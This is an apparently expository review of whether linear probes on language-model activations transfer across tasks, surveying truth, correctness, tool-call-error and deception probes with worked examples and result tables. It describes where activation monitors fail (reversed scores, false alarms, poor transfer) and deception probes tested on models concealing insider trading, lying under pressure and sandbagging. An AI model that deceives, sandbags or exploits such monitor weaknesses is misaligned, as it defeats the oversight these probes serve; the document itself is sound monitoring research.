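# Do linear probes generalise across tasks? Transfer tests and weight similarity in the monitoring of language models

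## What a linear probe is and what it means for one to generalise

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property such as "this answer is wrong" or "this statement is true" from the numbers a language model computes internally. Training a probe does not change the model. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the method in 2016 for image-recognition networks. Researchers now use it to study what language models represent, and companies use it to monitor deployed models for misuse.

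A probe generalises, or transfers, if it still works, without retraining, on a task other than the one it was trained on. Researchers disagree about how far probes do this. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) classifies the findings of eleven earlier papers as promising in two, mixed in four and generally negative in five. The findings differ partly because the papers use different labels, kinds of new task and standards of success.

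### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers. Each layer takes this list as input and adds its output to it, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Within a layer, attention blocks move information between token positions, and small neural networks called MLPs transform each position separately (*Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, 2023).

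The residual stream at one layer and one token position is a vector of activations. This vector has 3,584 entries in Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model common in this literature, and 8,192 in Llama-3.3-70B. A 100-token conversation in a 28-layer model produces 2,800 such vectors, so anyone training a probe has to choose which layers and positions to read.

Azizian and colleagues read the last layer at the token that ends the answer. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, read a middle layer at the punctuation mark that closes a statement, because swapping activations there changed whether the model labelled the statement true. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, look for the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. A probe can also average over many tokens or learn how much each token should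 count. Comparing probes' weights makes sense only if the probes read the same model and, in practice, the same layer.

### Three ways to find the weights

A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation vector h by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w·h + b

The probe's weights form a vector w, which defines a direction in activation space. The score measures how far an activation lies along that direction.

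Neuroscientists who use such a classifier to read a stimulus from recorded brain activity call it a decoder and call w its decoder weights. Some work on language models also uses the word, including *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026). Decoder weights in this sense are probe weights, not the parameters of a decoder-only transformer (the architecture of most language models) or of the decoder in a sparse autoencoder (a separate network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features).

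Logistic regression is the most common way to choose w. It turns the score into a probability with the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and searches for the w and b that fit N labelled examples best. In the version of Azizian and colleagues, yᵢ is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and training minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

An example with a score of 3 on the correct side adds about 0.05 to the sum, while one equally far on the wrong side adds about 3.05. The last term penalises large weights. Each activation has thousands of entries and there are sometimes only hundreds of examples, so many different weight vectors separate the training classes perfectly. The penalty λ helps determine which of them training produces.

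The mean-difference vector needs no search. It is the average activation of the positive class minus the average activation of the negative class:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

Marks and Tegmark give a geometric argument for what they call a mass-mean probe, whose weight vector is the difference between the two class means. Suppose the model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two directions are not at right angles. Logistic regression will tilt its weights to cancel interference from the unrelated feature. The tilted vector classifies the training data well but no longer points along truth. The mean difference points along truth as long as the unrelated feature is equally common in both classes.

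Linear discriminant analysis, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936, computes the tilt explicitly:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies among examples with the same label, and which entries vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions that vary widely within a class. For example, suppose activations have two entries and the class averages differ by 1 on each. If the entries vary independently within a class, with variance 1 on the first and 9 on the second, the mean-difference vector is (1, 1) and the discriminant vector is (1, 1/9). Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the discriminant direction, given unlimited data and equal covariance in both classes. They multiply by the inverse only when the test examples come from the same dataset as the training examples,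 and use the plain mean difference when they test transfer.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two weight vectors agree in direction:

cos(w_A, w_B) = (w_A·w_B) / (‖w_A‖ ‖w_B‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths. For (1, 1) and (1, 1/9) it is 0.78, so two probes can point in noticeably different directions even when they are trained on the same examples for the same task. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*) argue for a covariance-weighted cosine, which weights each direction by how much the target task's activations vary along it.

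### Measuring success with AUROC

Most papers report a probe's success as AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Suppose a probe that detects wrong answers scores two wrong answers at 2.1 and 0.4, and three right answers at 0.9, −0.3 and −1.2. There are six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer at 2.1 scores above all three right ones, and the one at 0.4 scores above two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

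AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 10 to all five scores leaves it at 0.83, but an alarm set to go off above zero would now go off every time. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, prefer AUROC to accuracy because no fixed threshold is comparable between probe methods, or between the training data and a new dataset. But a working monitor still needs a threshold, and a high AUROC on a new task doesn't show whether the old one still works, only that the probe still ranks examples well.

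An AUROC below 0.5 means that the order is reversed. Changing the sign of every score in the example would give 1/6. Orgad and colleagues report whichever is larger, the AUROC or 1 minus the AUROC, so a reversed signal also counts as transfer. This is reasonable for testing whether the activations carry information along that direction, but a monitor with a reversed probe would flag the right answers and pass the wrong ones.

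### Truth, correctness and deception

Research on "truthfulness" often fails to distinguish three targets for probes. A truth probe predicts whether a statement that the model reads is true. Marks and Tegmark consider only plain factual claims, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They exclude question answering, dishonest expressions of opinion, and false statements that a model makes because the user asked for them.

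A correctness probe classifies the model's own answers as correct or incorrect. Orgad and colleagues build its training data by asking a model questions, letting it answer freely and comparing each answer with a reference. The labels depend on the model, since another model would get different questions wrong.

A deception probe is meant to detect when a model says something it represents as false. Labelling a statement as deceptive therefore requires some measure of what the model represents as true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) obtains one by asking the model about a fact several times without pressure. If the answers agree, it treats the common answer as the model's belief and counts a contradictory statement under pressure as a lie. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that honesty has no operational definition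 where researchers have no insight into what the model represents as true. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses a narrower target, strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. This excludes known falsehoods told without that intent.

Suppose a user writes, "Sydney is the capital of Australia. Is that right?" The capital is Canberra, so the statement is false whatever the model does next. The other two labels depend on what the model represents as true and on what it replies.

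| Capital, as the model represents it | Reply | Statement read | Model's answer | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "No" | false | correct | no |
| Sydney, by mistake | "Yes" | false | wrong | no |
| Canberra, with a prompt that rewards flattery | "Yes" | false | wrong | yes |
| Sydney, by mistake, with a prompt to mislead | "No" | false | correct | yes |

The second row is an honest mistake. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a football example in which a referee sincerely reports the linesmen's mistaken offside call. The fourth row is a lie that happens to be true.

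Few datasets contain all four cases. In most datasets, the lies are also false statements and wrong answers, so a probe can score well by detecting any of the three. Some researchers build data in which these labels differ. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tell the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then violates the user's expectation, so they label it as the lie. Bajwa and Poesio build each training pair for deception from one of 306 true facts, with its last words cut off. Both members of a pair contain the same unfinished fact and differ only in whether an earlier instruction describes the assistant as deceptive or honest.

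### Kinds of transfer, from near to far

"Out of distribution" is the usual term for test data that differ from the training data, and it covers very different changes. For Bajwa and Poesio it means in one case a move from geography and similar subjects to arithmetic within a single dialogue template, and in another a move from synthetic single messages to real conversations. A rough order by distance is more informative:

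1. New examples come from the same dataset as the training data, like the fifth of their facts that Bajwa and Poesio hold back. Success here rules out mere memorising. It cannot show that the probe has learned its target, because anything that accompanies the target in the training data accompanies it in the held-out data too.
2. A new format keeps the subject matter and changes the wording. Marks and Tegmark pair statements that a city is in a country with versions that contain "not".
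3. A new error type can appear within a single task. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and found that the model repeats some errors almost every time, while on other questions it produces more than ten different answers. A probe that has seen mostly scattered guesses may then meet a fixed misconception.
4. A new dataset of the same skill might be Natural Questions after TriviaQA. Both call for general knowledge.
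5. An unrelated task calls for a different skill, as when a probe trained on trivia has to judge answers to the mathematical word problems of GSM8K.
6. A different state changes the target itself. An example is a truth probe that has to detect lies told to agree with the user.

The order ranks how much changes, but a larger change is not necessarily harder for a probe to handle. Marks and Tegmark note that adding the word "not" was enough to make some early probes fail. The direction of transfer also matters. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports a probe that transfers well from a task about logical entailment to trivia, but transfer from trivia to entailment is close to chance.

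### Why monitoring needs transfer

Probes are attractive as monitors because they add little computation. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe needs little more than one weighted sum per token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. When a probe's score passes a threshold, the system can intervene before the model continues. The team trained the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations but left out long prompts, which would have raised training costs more than tenfold. Attacks in long prompts, known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and automatically generated attacks appeared only in the tests. The probes therefore had to handle inputs unlike their training data, despite a well-defined target and a large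 company's resources.

Labels are even scarcer for errors and deception. A correctness label needs a reference answer, which exists for trivia and arithmetic but seldom for a legal memorandum or a research plan. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples of strategic deception that they can label confidently. They object that nobody can currently test whether a detector trained on simple or role-played lies carries over to the serious cases, though they do not claim that it will fail. Some failures will also take forms that nobody has seen yet, so there are no labelled examples of them.

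A developer who relies on a probe for tasks without labels is extrapolating from tasks that have them. The usual justification is that the same internal state, something like "this is wrong", recurs in the model across tasks. Smith and colleagues think a detector can be expected to generalise only if some consistent mechanism of this kind exists. Either of two findings is supposed to establish that tasks share such a state: a probe trained on one task works on another, or probes trained on different tasks have similar weights.

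Azizian and colleagues conclude from poor transfer between tasks and nearly perpendicular probe weights that each task has its own geometry of truth. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues call that reasoning flawed, because a general direction may exist that the training procedure failed to find. They add that good transfer and similar weights do not rule out directions specific to one task.

A toy example, adapted from an argument by Marks and Tegmark, shows how the inferences can go wrong. Suppose activations have two entries, one for truth and one for how closely the terms in a statement are associated, as "Beijing" and "China" are. Among plain statements about cities, true ones have the activation (1, 1) and false ones (−1, −1). With "not" inserted, true statements have (1, −1) and false ones (−1, 1). A probe with weights (1, 2) separates the plain statements perfectly, with scores of 3 and −3.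 On the negated statements, it scores true ones −1 and false ones 1, so its AUROC is 0. A probe for the negated statements might have weights (1, −2), which have a cosine similarity of −0.6 with the first probe's weights. The first probe fails to transfer and the two probes' weights are dissimilar, even though both tasks share the same truth entry and both probes give it the same weight.

A probe with weights (0, 1) ignores truth. It still transfers perfectly from plain statements about cities to statements about Spanish vocabulary, as long as the true statements in both sets pair closely associated words. A probe trained on the vocabulary statements could have identical weights, giving a cosine similarity of 1. The state that the two tasks share in this case is association, not truth.

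## Transfer tests for errors and truth

Marks and Tegmark trained truth probes on one set of short factual statements and found that the probes also separated true from false statements on other subjects. They concluded that large enough models represent the truth of such statements along a direction that a linear probe can find. Tests on models' own answers, arithmetic steps and requests to other software have given much less consistent results.

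### The dispute over negation

Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth value but changes few of its words, so negation is a simple test of whether a probe tracks truth or something correlated with it. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2024) reported that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, and attributed the failure to the probing methods.

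Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, offered a geometric explanation and a repair. In their account, truth affects activations along two directions. Along the first, t_G, true statements lie on one side and false ones on the other, with or without a negation. Along the second, t_P, the two sides swap when the statement contains a negation. Once the average activation is subtracted, a statement's activation is roughly

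h ≈ τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. A mean-difference probe trained only on affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, its score for a negated statement is proportional to τ(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²). The probe transfers if t_G is longer, and its scores reverse if t_P is longer. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves t_G.

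Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the inconsistency comes from weaker models rather than from the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and tested them on negated versions. They used eight models from Meta's Llama family and four kinds of probe, three of them linear and one a small neural network. They counted an AUROC above 0.5 as success. The probes succeeded on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the version of Llama-3.1-70B trained to follow instructions. In the stronger models, all four kinds of probe gave nearly the same results, which supports the argument that transfer depends more on the model than on the kind of probe.

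The success criterion is lenient, since an AUROC of 0.55 passes but would be nearly useless in a monitor. The comparison also uses only one layer per model, which Bao and colleagues chose because true and false statements lay furthest apart there relative to the spread within each class. In Llama-2-7B this measure peaked clearly for only one topic, Spanish translation, so the chosen layer may have been a poor choice for the others.

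The two explanations are compatible. In the formula above, t_G would be long relative to t_P in a stronger model. Bao and colleagues leave out Bürger's method partly because they expect a similar pattern, in which the direction found from affirmative statements converges with the general truth direction as models improve.

They also checked whether the probes could have created a truth direction from arbitrary activations. In a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, the four probes reached AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.58 when trained and tested on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for all four in the trained model. The structure the probes use therefore comes from the model's training, though this test can't show that the structure represents truth.

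The same team then trained probes on all their simple statements, affirmative and negated, and tested the probes on questions paired with answers. They performed above chance on TriviaQA and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. On MMLU, they generally had higher AUROCs than probes trained on MMLU, so a clean set of simple statements can be better training data than examples from the target task.

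In a practical test, Bao and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer each TriviaQA question 20 times and kept the answers that a probe classified as true. Answer accuracy rose from 55.3% to 64.1%. By these figures, the filter kept 93% of the right answers but removed only about 35% of the wrong ones.

### Ten tasks and the model's output probabilities

A correctness probe has to recognise the model's own mistakes, which can sound more plausible than a statement a researcher has made false. Orgad and colleagues ran the broadest early test on such mistakes, with ten datasets and four models: Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and an instruction-tuned version of each. After discarding refusals, they trained logistic regression on the activations at the answer's own tokens. Most datasets supplied 10,000 training and 10,000 test examples.

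They compared the probes with a baseline that needs no access to activations. A model assigns every next token a raw score, called a logit, which it converts into a probability. The baseline uses the lowest logit among the answer's tokens, on the assumption that an answer is more likely to be wrong when the model had low confidence in some part of it. The table gives AUROCs for the instruction-tuned Mistral model, with each probe trained and tested on the same dataset.

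| Dataset | What the model has to do | Probe | Lowest logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | answer trivia questions | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| HotpotQA | combine several facts | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| HotpotQA with context | combine facts from supplied documents | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Movies | name the actor who played a role | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Natural Questions with context | answer from a supplied page | 0.86 | 0.69 |
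| Winobias | resolve pronouns despite gender stereotypes | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Winogrande | resolve pronouns by common sense | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| NLI | decide whether one sentence follows from another | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Math | solve arithmetic problems | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| IMDB | classify film reviews as positive or negative | 0.97 | 0.87 |

Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other nine. Most scores were above 0.5, but probes from other tasks rarely did better than a baseline that used only the lowest logit on the same target task. The scores are therefore weak evidence for a shared correctness signal.

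However, probes did transfer within two groups of tasks: TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies, which all require recalling facts, and Winobias, Winogrande and NLI, which all require common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have many "skill-specific" signals of correctness rather than a single universal one. They could not explain some of the pattern, including an asymmetry between TriviaQA and Math.

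Orgad and colleagues report max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC), so a probe whose signal is reversed on the target task still counts as a success. This score can never fall below 0.5, so a table full of values slightly above 0.5 is weak evidence of transfer. A monitor with a fixed sign could not use a reversed probe. A developer could flip the sign after checking some labelled answers from the target task, but transfer is meant to make those labels unnecessary.

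The choice of layer and token also favoured transfer. For each target task, the researchers picked the layer and token that worked best on that task, then trained probes from the other tasks at the same layer and token. This too requires labels from the target task. Even with this advantage, most transfer failed to beat the baseline, which makes the negative result stronger.

Two detectors with equal AUROCs can make different mistakes, so a probe that only matches the logits may still use other information. Confidence is a plausible explanation for much of the transfer, but the baseline comparison can't establish it. Confidence explains the common-sense group least well, because the lowest logit is close to chance on all three of those tasks. Transfer within that group may reflect a shared skill, but a shared format may also contribute, since Winobias and Winogrande both involve deciding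 which of two people or things a pronoun refers to.

### Trivia, arithmetic and word problems

A probe can also predict an error before the model has written anything. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) built a probe from the difference in mean activations, at the last token of the question, between questions the model went on to answer correctly and those it got wrong. They trained on TriviaQA and tested on five other datasets, with six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

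For comparison, they trained a classifier on the question's text embedding, a list of numbers that a separate OpenAI model computes from the text. This classifier can learn which questions tend to be hard for the model, but it does not use the model's activations. The table gives the range over the six models. "Accuracy" is the share of correct predictions with a threshold set on the training data.

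| Test data | TriviaQA probe, AUROC | Text classifier, AUROC | TriviaQA probe, accuracy | Probe trained on the test task, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.67–0.75 | 0.67–0.75 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.51–0.64 | 0.65–0.79 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.80 | 0.71–0.81 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.51–0.61 | 0.64–0.78 |
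| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.52–0.85 | 0.83–0.96 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65–0.67 |

The text classifier predicted better than the probe on TriviaQA in five of the six models, but the probe was much better on birth years, cities and simple arithmetic. The activations therefore contain information about the model's chances of answering correctly that is not in the wording of the question, and some of this information transfers between subjects. The model's own confidence, stated as a percentage, was usually a worse predictor than the probe. One exception was Llama-3.3-70B on simple arithmetic, where stated confidence scored 0.91 and the probe 0.84.

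Transfer fails on GSM8K. More training data did not help, and the largest model had the lowest AUROC of the six, 0.499. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models may represent factual and arithmetic correctness along different directions. But their results on simple arithmetic count against that division, since a trivia probe works well on questions such as "What is 5 plus 2?".

Another possibility is that the activations at the end of a word problem contain little information about whether a solution of several steps will succeed, which would leave little for a transferred probe to detect. Even probes trained on GSM8K itself reach only 0.65 to 0.67 accuracy, compared with at least 0.83 for probes trained on simple arithmetic.

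The accuracy columns show that a threshold set on one task can work badly on another. In Ministral 8B, the trivia probe has an AUROC of 0.84 on the city questions, but its accuracy is only 0.50 with the threshold from TriviaQA. A probe trained on the city questions reaches an accuracy of 0.77.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, obtained much better transfer to GSM8K by testing something narrower. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, three-digit additions such as "327+471=" and read its activations at the equals sign. One probe predicted the first digit of the model's answer, and another predicted the first digit of the correct sum. If the two predictions differed, the detector reported an error. On 800 additions, half of which the model got wrong, most of their detectors were over 90% accurate.

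Sun and colleagues then applied the detectors, without retraining, to word problems from GSM8K that need only addition. The model wrote out its reasoning with each calculation in a fixed form, <a+b=c>, which gave 685 steps to check. Accuracy was about 85%, nearly the same as for detectors trained on these steps. They also used one detector to flag suspicious steps, which they then asked the model to redo. It flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. With the best-performing prompts, the model corrected 11.8% of the wrong steps and left all the right ones unchanged.

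This result is only partly about linear probes. A single weight vector that predicted the digit as a number performed poorly at every layer. The detectors that worked used two weight vectors to find an angle on a circle, a separate weight vector for each digit, or a small neural network. The model seems to arrange digits in a circle, and no single direction puts the points of a circle in order. The representation of digits transfers here, and the presence of an error is computed from it by the detector, so the model need not have a direction that means "this is wrong".

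The probes do not seem to have learned to add the numbers themselves. Sun and colleagues found that probes could recover the digits of the two numbers at layer 5, with accuracies of 88% to 100%, but could predict the correct sum well only in much later layers. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have predicted the sum well as soon as both numbers were available.

### Error types missing from the training data

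Errors within one task can differ as much as the tasks do. Orgad and colleagues grouped their trivia questions by how the model's answers varied when it was asked repeatedly, then trained probes to recognise the groups. The probes identified questions that produced many different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but reached only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model kept repeating the same mistake. Consistent mistakes therefore seem harder to recognise from activations than varied ones, so a probe's average score can hide a weakness on particular errors.

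*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between types of error in tool calls, in which a model outputs the name of a function and its arguments for another program to run. A call can fail because the model names a function that doesn't exist, omits an argument or supplies one of the wrong type. A call can also run normally but contain a wrong value, such as the wrong date for a booking, which ordinary software checks would miss.

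Yeats and colleagues ran 18 models on 750 examples from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, and dropped the models that made too many errors. They then trained logistic regression probes on the last token of each call. In the main transfer test, they trained the probes on wrong values, missing arguments and invalid syntax, and tested them on unnecessary calls, invented names and wrong types. AUROC exceeded 0.75 for many models, both in this test and when the training and test errors were swapped, and was about 0.05 to 0.1 higher for 70-billion-parameter models than for models of about 8 billion. They take this as evidence that the probes learn general features of incorrect calls.

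Some of the listed error types have few examples. Qwen3-8B, for example, made 84 errors. In the first group, 41 of the 43 errors were wrong values, and in the second, 31 of the 41 were wrong types. For this model, the test mostly measures transfer between wrong values and wrong types.

Programming language is another possible explanation. Qwen3-8B got about 96% of the Python examples right but only about 60% of those in Java and JavaScript. Those two languages account for 70% of its errors and 14% of its correct calls. A detector that recognised only the language would therefore have an AUROC of 0.78 on this model's errors. Yeats and colleagues do not report probe results by language on this benchmark, so it is unclear how much of the transfer depends on programming language.

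A second experiment avoids some of these problems. Yeats and colleagues took 35,781 Python tool calls from the Glaive dataset and trained probes on wrong-value errors alone, using five models of about 8 billion parameters. Within Glaive, AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.98, so the probes can detect errors even when every call is in the same programming language. When the researchers trained on Glaive and tested on the Berkeley examples, or the reverse, AUROC peaked at only about 0.70 to 0.75, in the middle layers, although both datasets involved the same skill and type of error.

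The probes raised many false alarms even without a change of dataset. When set to catch 90% of the wrong calls, probes on the 70-billion-parameter models also flagged about 34% of the correct ones. If 100 of 1,000 calls were wrong, these probes would catch 90 of them and raise about 306 false alarms. For the smaller models, the false-alarm rate was 50% to 60%.

### Choosing among supplied answers

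A probe may predict errors by detecting how difficult each question is. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) controls for difficulty by comparing answers to the same question. For each question, the probe scores one correct answer and at least one wrong one, and it succeeds only if the correct answer scores highest.

The researchers trained a linear probe on each of six benchmarks, using the layer of Llama-3.1-8B that worked best on held-out training data, and tested the probes on eight benchmarks. ARC and OpenBookQA contain science questions. CommonsenseQA covers everyday objects and situations, and Social IQa covers people's motives and reactions. In HellaSwag, the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of an event, and in Story Cloze, the right ending to a short story. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each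 probe chose the correct answer. Each row is a test benchmark, and each of the first six columns of figures is a probe, named after its training benchmark. Italics mark a probe's results on its own training benchmark. "Model likelihood" is the result of choosing the answer to which the model assigns the highest average log-probability per token.

| Tested on | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | Social IQa | HellaSwag | Chance | Model likelihood |
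|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | *69.0* | 66.2 | 57.8 | 50.5 | 53.6 | 40.3 | 25.0 | 45.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 79.3 | *84.6* | 64.6 | 66.2 | 64.6 | 45.3 | 25.0 | 57.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 67.0 | 72.6 | *79.8* | 66.6 | 66.6 | 41.6 | 25.0 | 50.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 50.9 | 56.3 | 44.7 | *72.5* | 47.2 | 38.2 | 20.0 | 44.7 |
| Social IQa | 52.6 | 51.4 | 49.2 | 52.6 | *64.5* | 41.6 | 33.3 | 44.5 |
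| HellaSwag | 62.1 | 64.3 | 52.2 | 47.1 | 31.6 | *86.4* | 25.0 | 79.0 |
| MMLU | 45.1 | 48.5 | 39.6 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 27.1 | 25.0 | 40.8 |
| Story Cloze | 91.3 | 88.3 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 83.0 | 85.4 | 50.0 | 77.9 |

All 42 transfer results are above chance, though the probe trained on HellaSwag is barely above it on MMLU. Probes trained on one part of ARC lose little on the other part. In most of the remaining transfers, the probe does much worse than one trained on the target dataset.

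Transfer to factual errors was weaker. The researchers tested probes from ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy and CommonsenseQA on FACTOR, where each wrong answer changes one fact in a correct passage. Chance is 25%. The probes averaged 30% on Wikipedia passages and 31% on news, while choosing answers by the model's own likelihood scored 58% and 72%. On FACTOR's expert passages, the probe from ARC-Easy chose correctly 73% of the time and the one from ARC-Challenge only 45%, but that test has just 236 questions.

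The study attributes poor transfer partly to the wording of the answers. A probe trained on activations can rely on words or formats that happen to accompany correct answers in the training data. To measure how much information about wording each detector receives, the researchers tried to reconstruct an answer's wording from the detector's input. The activation at the answer's last token explained 8.6% of the variation in wording. Averaging over all the answer's tokens raised this to 19.1% and slightly reduced accuracy. The changes in activations from one layer to the next explained only 0.7%.

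An earlier method uses only these changes. Its accuracy on ARC-Challenge is 62.2%, against 69.0% for the linear probe, but the gap shrinks to 0.9 points on benchmarks outside the training data. This fits the idea that some of the linear probe's advantage is specific to its training data. It doesn't show that wording is the cause, because activations can contain information that doesn't affect the probe's score.

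*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* proposes an alternative to the linear probe, a small neural network that computes one score from three inputs. These are the change in activations from layer to layer, their coarse location (the nearest of 128 learned patterns), and their direction at six layers, ignoring length. On unseen benchmarks, this detector averages 67% to 75%, depending on the training data, which is 10 to 21 points better than the linear probe.

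The improvement shows that a linear probe at one layer misses information that would transfer. Limiting the detector's access to wording may not be the main reason for the improvement, since the detector also uses more layers and tokens and is not linear. The detector has only been tested on choosing among supplied answers, so it may not be able to assess a single answer, as a monitor usually must.

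The researchers also checked whether answer length reveals the correct answer. They excluded their version of TriviaQA because choosing the shortest answer was right 89% of the time. On every benchmark they kept, this rule does worse than chance. That rules out choosing the shortest answer as a shortcut, but not choosing the longest. On OpenBookQA the shortest answer is correct only 3.8% of the time, which could mean that correct answers tend to be longer, although ties in length may also lower the figure.

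### Distance, conflicting results and asymmetry

Transfer generally weakens as tasks become less alike, but task names are a poor guide to similarity. Probes can still detect addition errors when the sums move into word problems, but they are much worse at detecting wrong-value errors in tool calls when tested on a second dataset of tool calls. Scores also depend on the difficulty of the target task. In five of the six models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested, the probe trained on trivia has a higher AUROC on cities than on trivia. It is therefore fairer to compare a transferred probe with one trained on the target task than with its own score on the task it was trained on.

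The opposite results on GSM8K are consistent with each other because the two studies test different things. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fail to predict from the problem alone whether the final answer will be right. Sun and colleagues succeed in checking one addition as the model performs it, in problems that contain no other operation. Neither result settles whether mathematics as a whole has its own correctness direction.

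The studies also disagree about whether transferred probes add anything to the model's output probabilities. Orgad and colleagues found that they rarely do, but in the table of results for supplied answers, the transferred probe beats the model's likelihood in 27 of 42 cases. This could be because Orgad's models wrote their own answers, so every answer was one that the model had found likely. When answers are supplied, a correct one can be phrased in an unlikely way, which makes likelihood a poor guide to correctness. Likelihood does beat the linear probe on HellaSwag and FACTOR, where the task is to recognise a natural continuation.

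Probes tend to transfer better in larger models, across negation and between types of tool-calling error. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues likewise found that probes transferred well between more pairs of datasets in Llama-3.3-70B than in the smaller models. None of these studies tested a model with more than 70 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the trend continues in the much more capable models that companies now deploy.

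The choice of training task can affect transfer as much as its distance from the target does. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that probes trained on TriviaQA transferred best, and suggest that the dataset's variety leaves fewer dataset-specific patterns for a probe to exploit. Among the reasoning benchmarks, the probe trained on HellaSwag transfers worst, even though it has the highest accuracy on its own training task.

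The difference remains after adjusting for how easy each target is. The ARC-Challenge probe achieves 60% of the above-chance performance of HellaSwag's own probe on HellaSwag. The HellaSwag probe achieves only 35% of the above-chance performance of ARC-Challenge's own probe on ARC-Challenge. Cosine similarity alone can't explain this gap, because the cosine between two probes' weights is the same in both directions.

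## Transfer tests for deception and other states

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a deception probe on short factual statements. The probe detected deception when a model concealed insider trading. Results on other models and datasets have since ranged from near-perfect detection to strongly reversed scores, with honest responses scoring as more deceptive than dishonest ones. Probes for high-stakes conversations and for grammatical errors, which are easier to label than lies, have transferred more consistently.

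### Apollo's probe

The probe reads layer 22 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how this kind of probe is trained. Researchers prompt the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and separately to pretend to be a deceptive one. They follow both prompts with the same statement, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal, rather than having the model write it. They then train a logistic regression to predict from the statement's activations which prompt preceded it.

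Training leaves out the last five tokens, so the training data includes "The blue whale is the" but not the words that make the statement true or false. This is meant to make the probe detect an intention to deceive rather than a falsehood. But the prompt alone determines the label, so the probe could also learn to detect the instruction.

The tests included concealed insider trading, role-play and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation). AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, although these scenarios look very different from the training statements.

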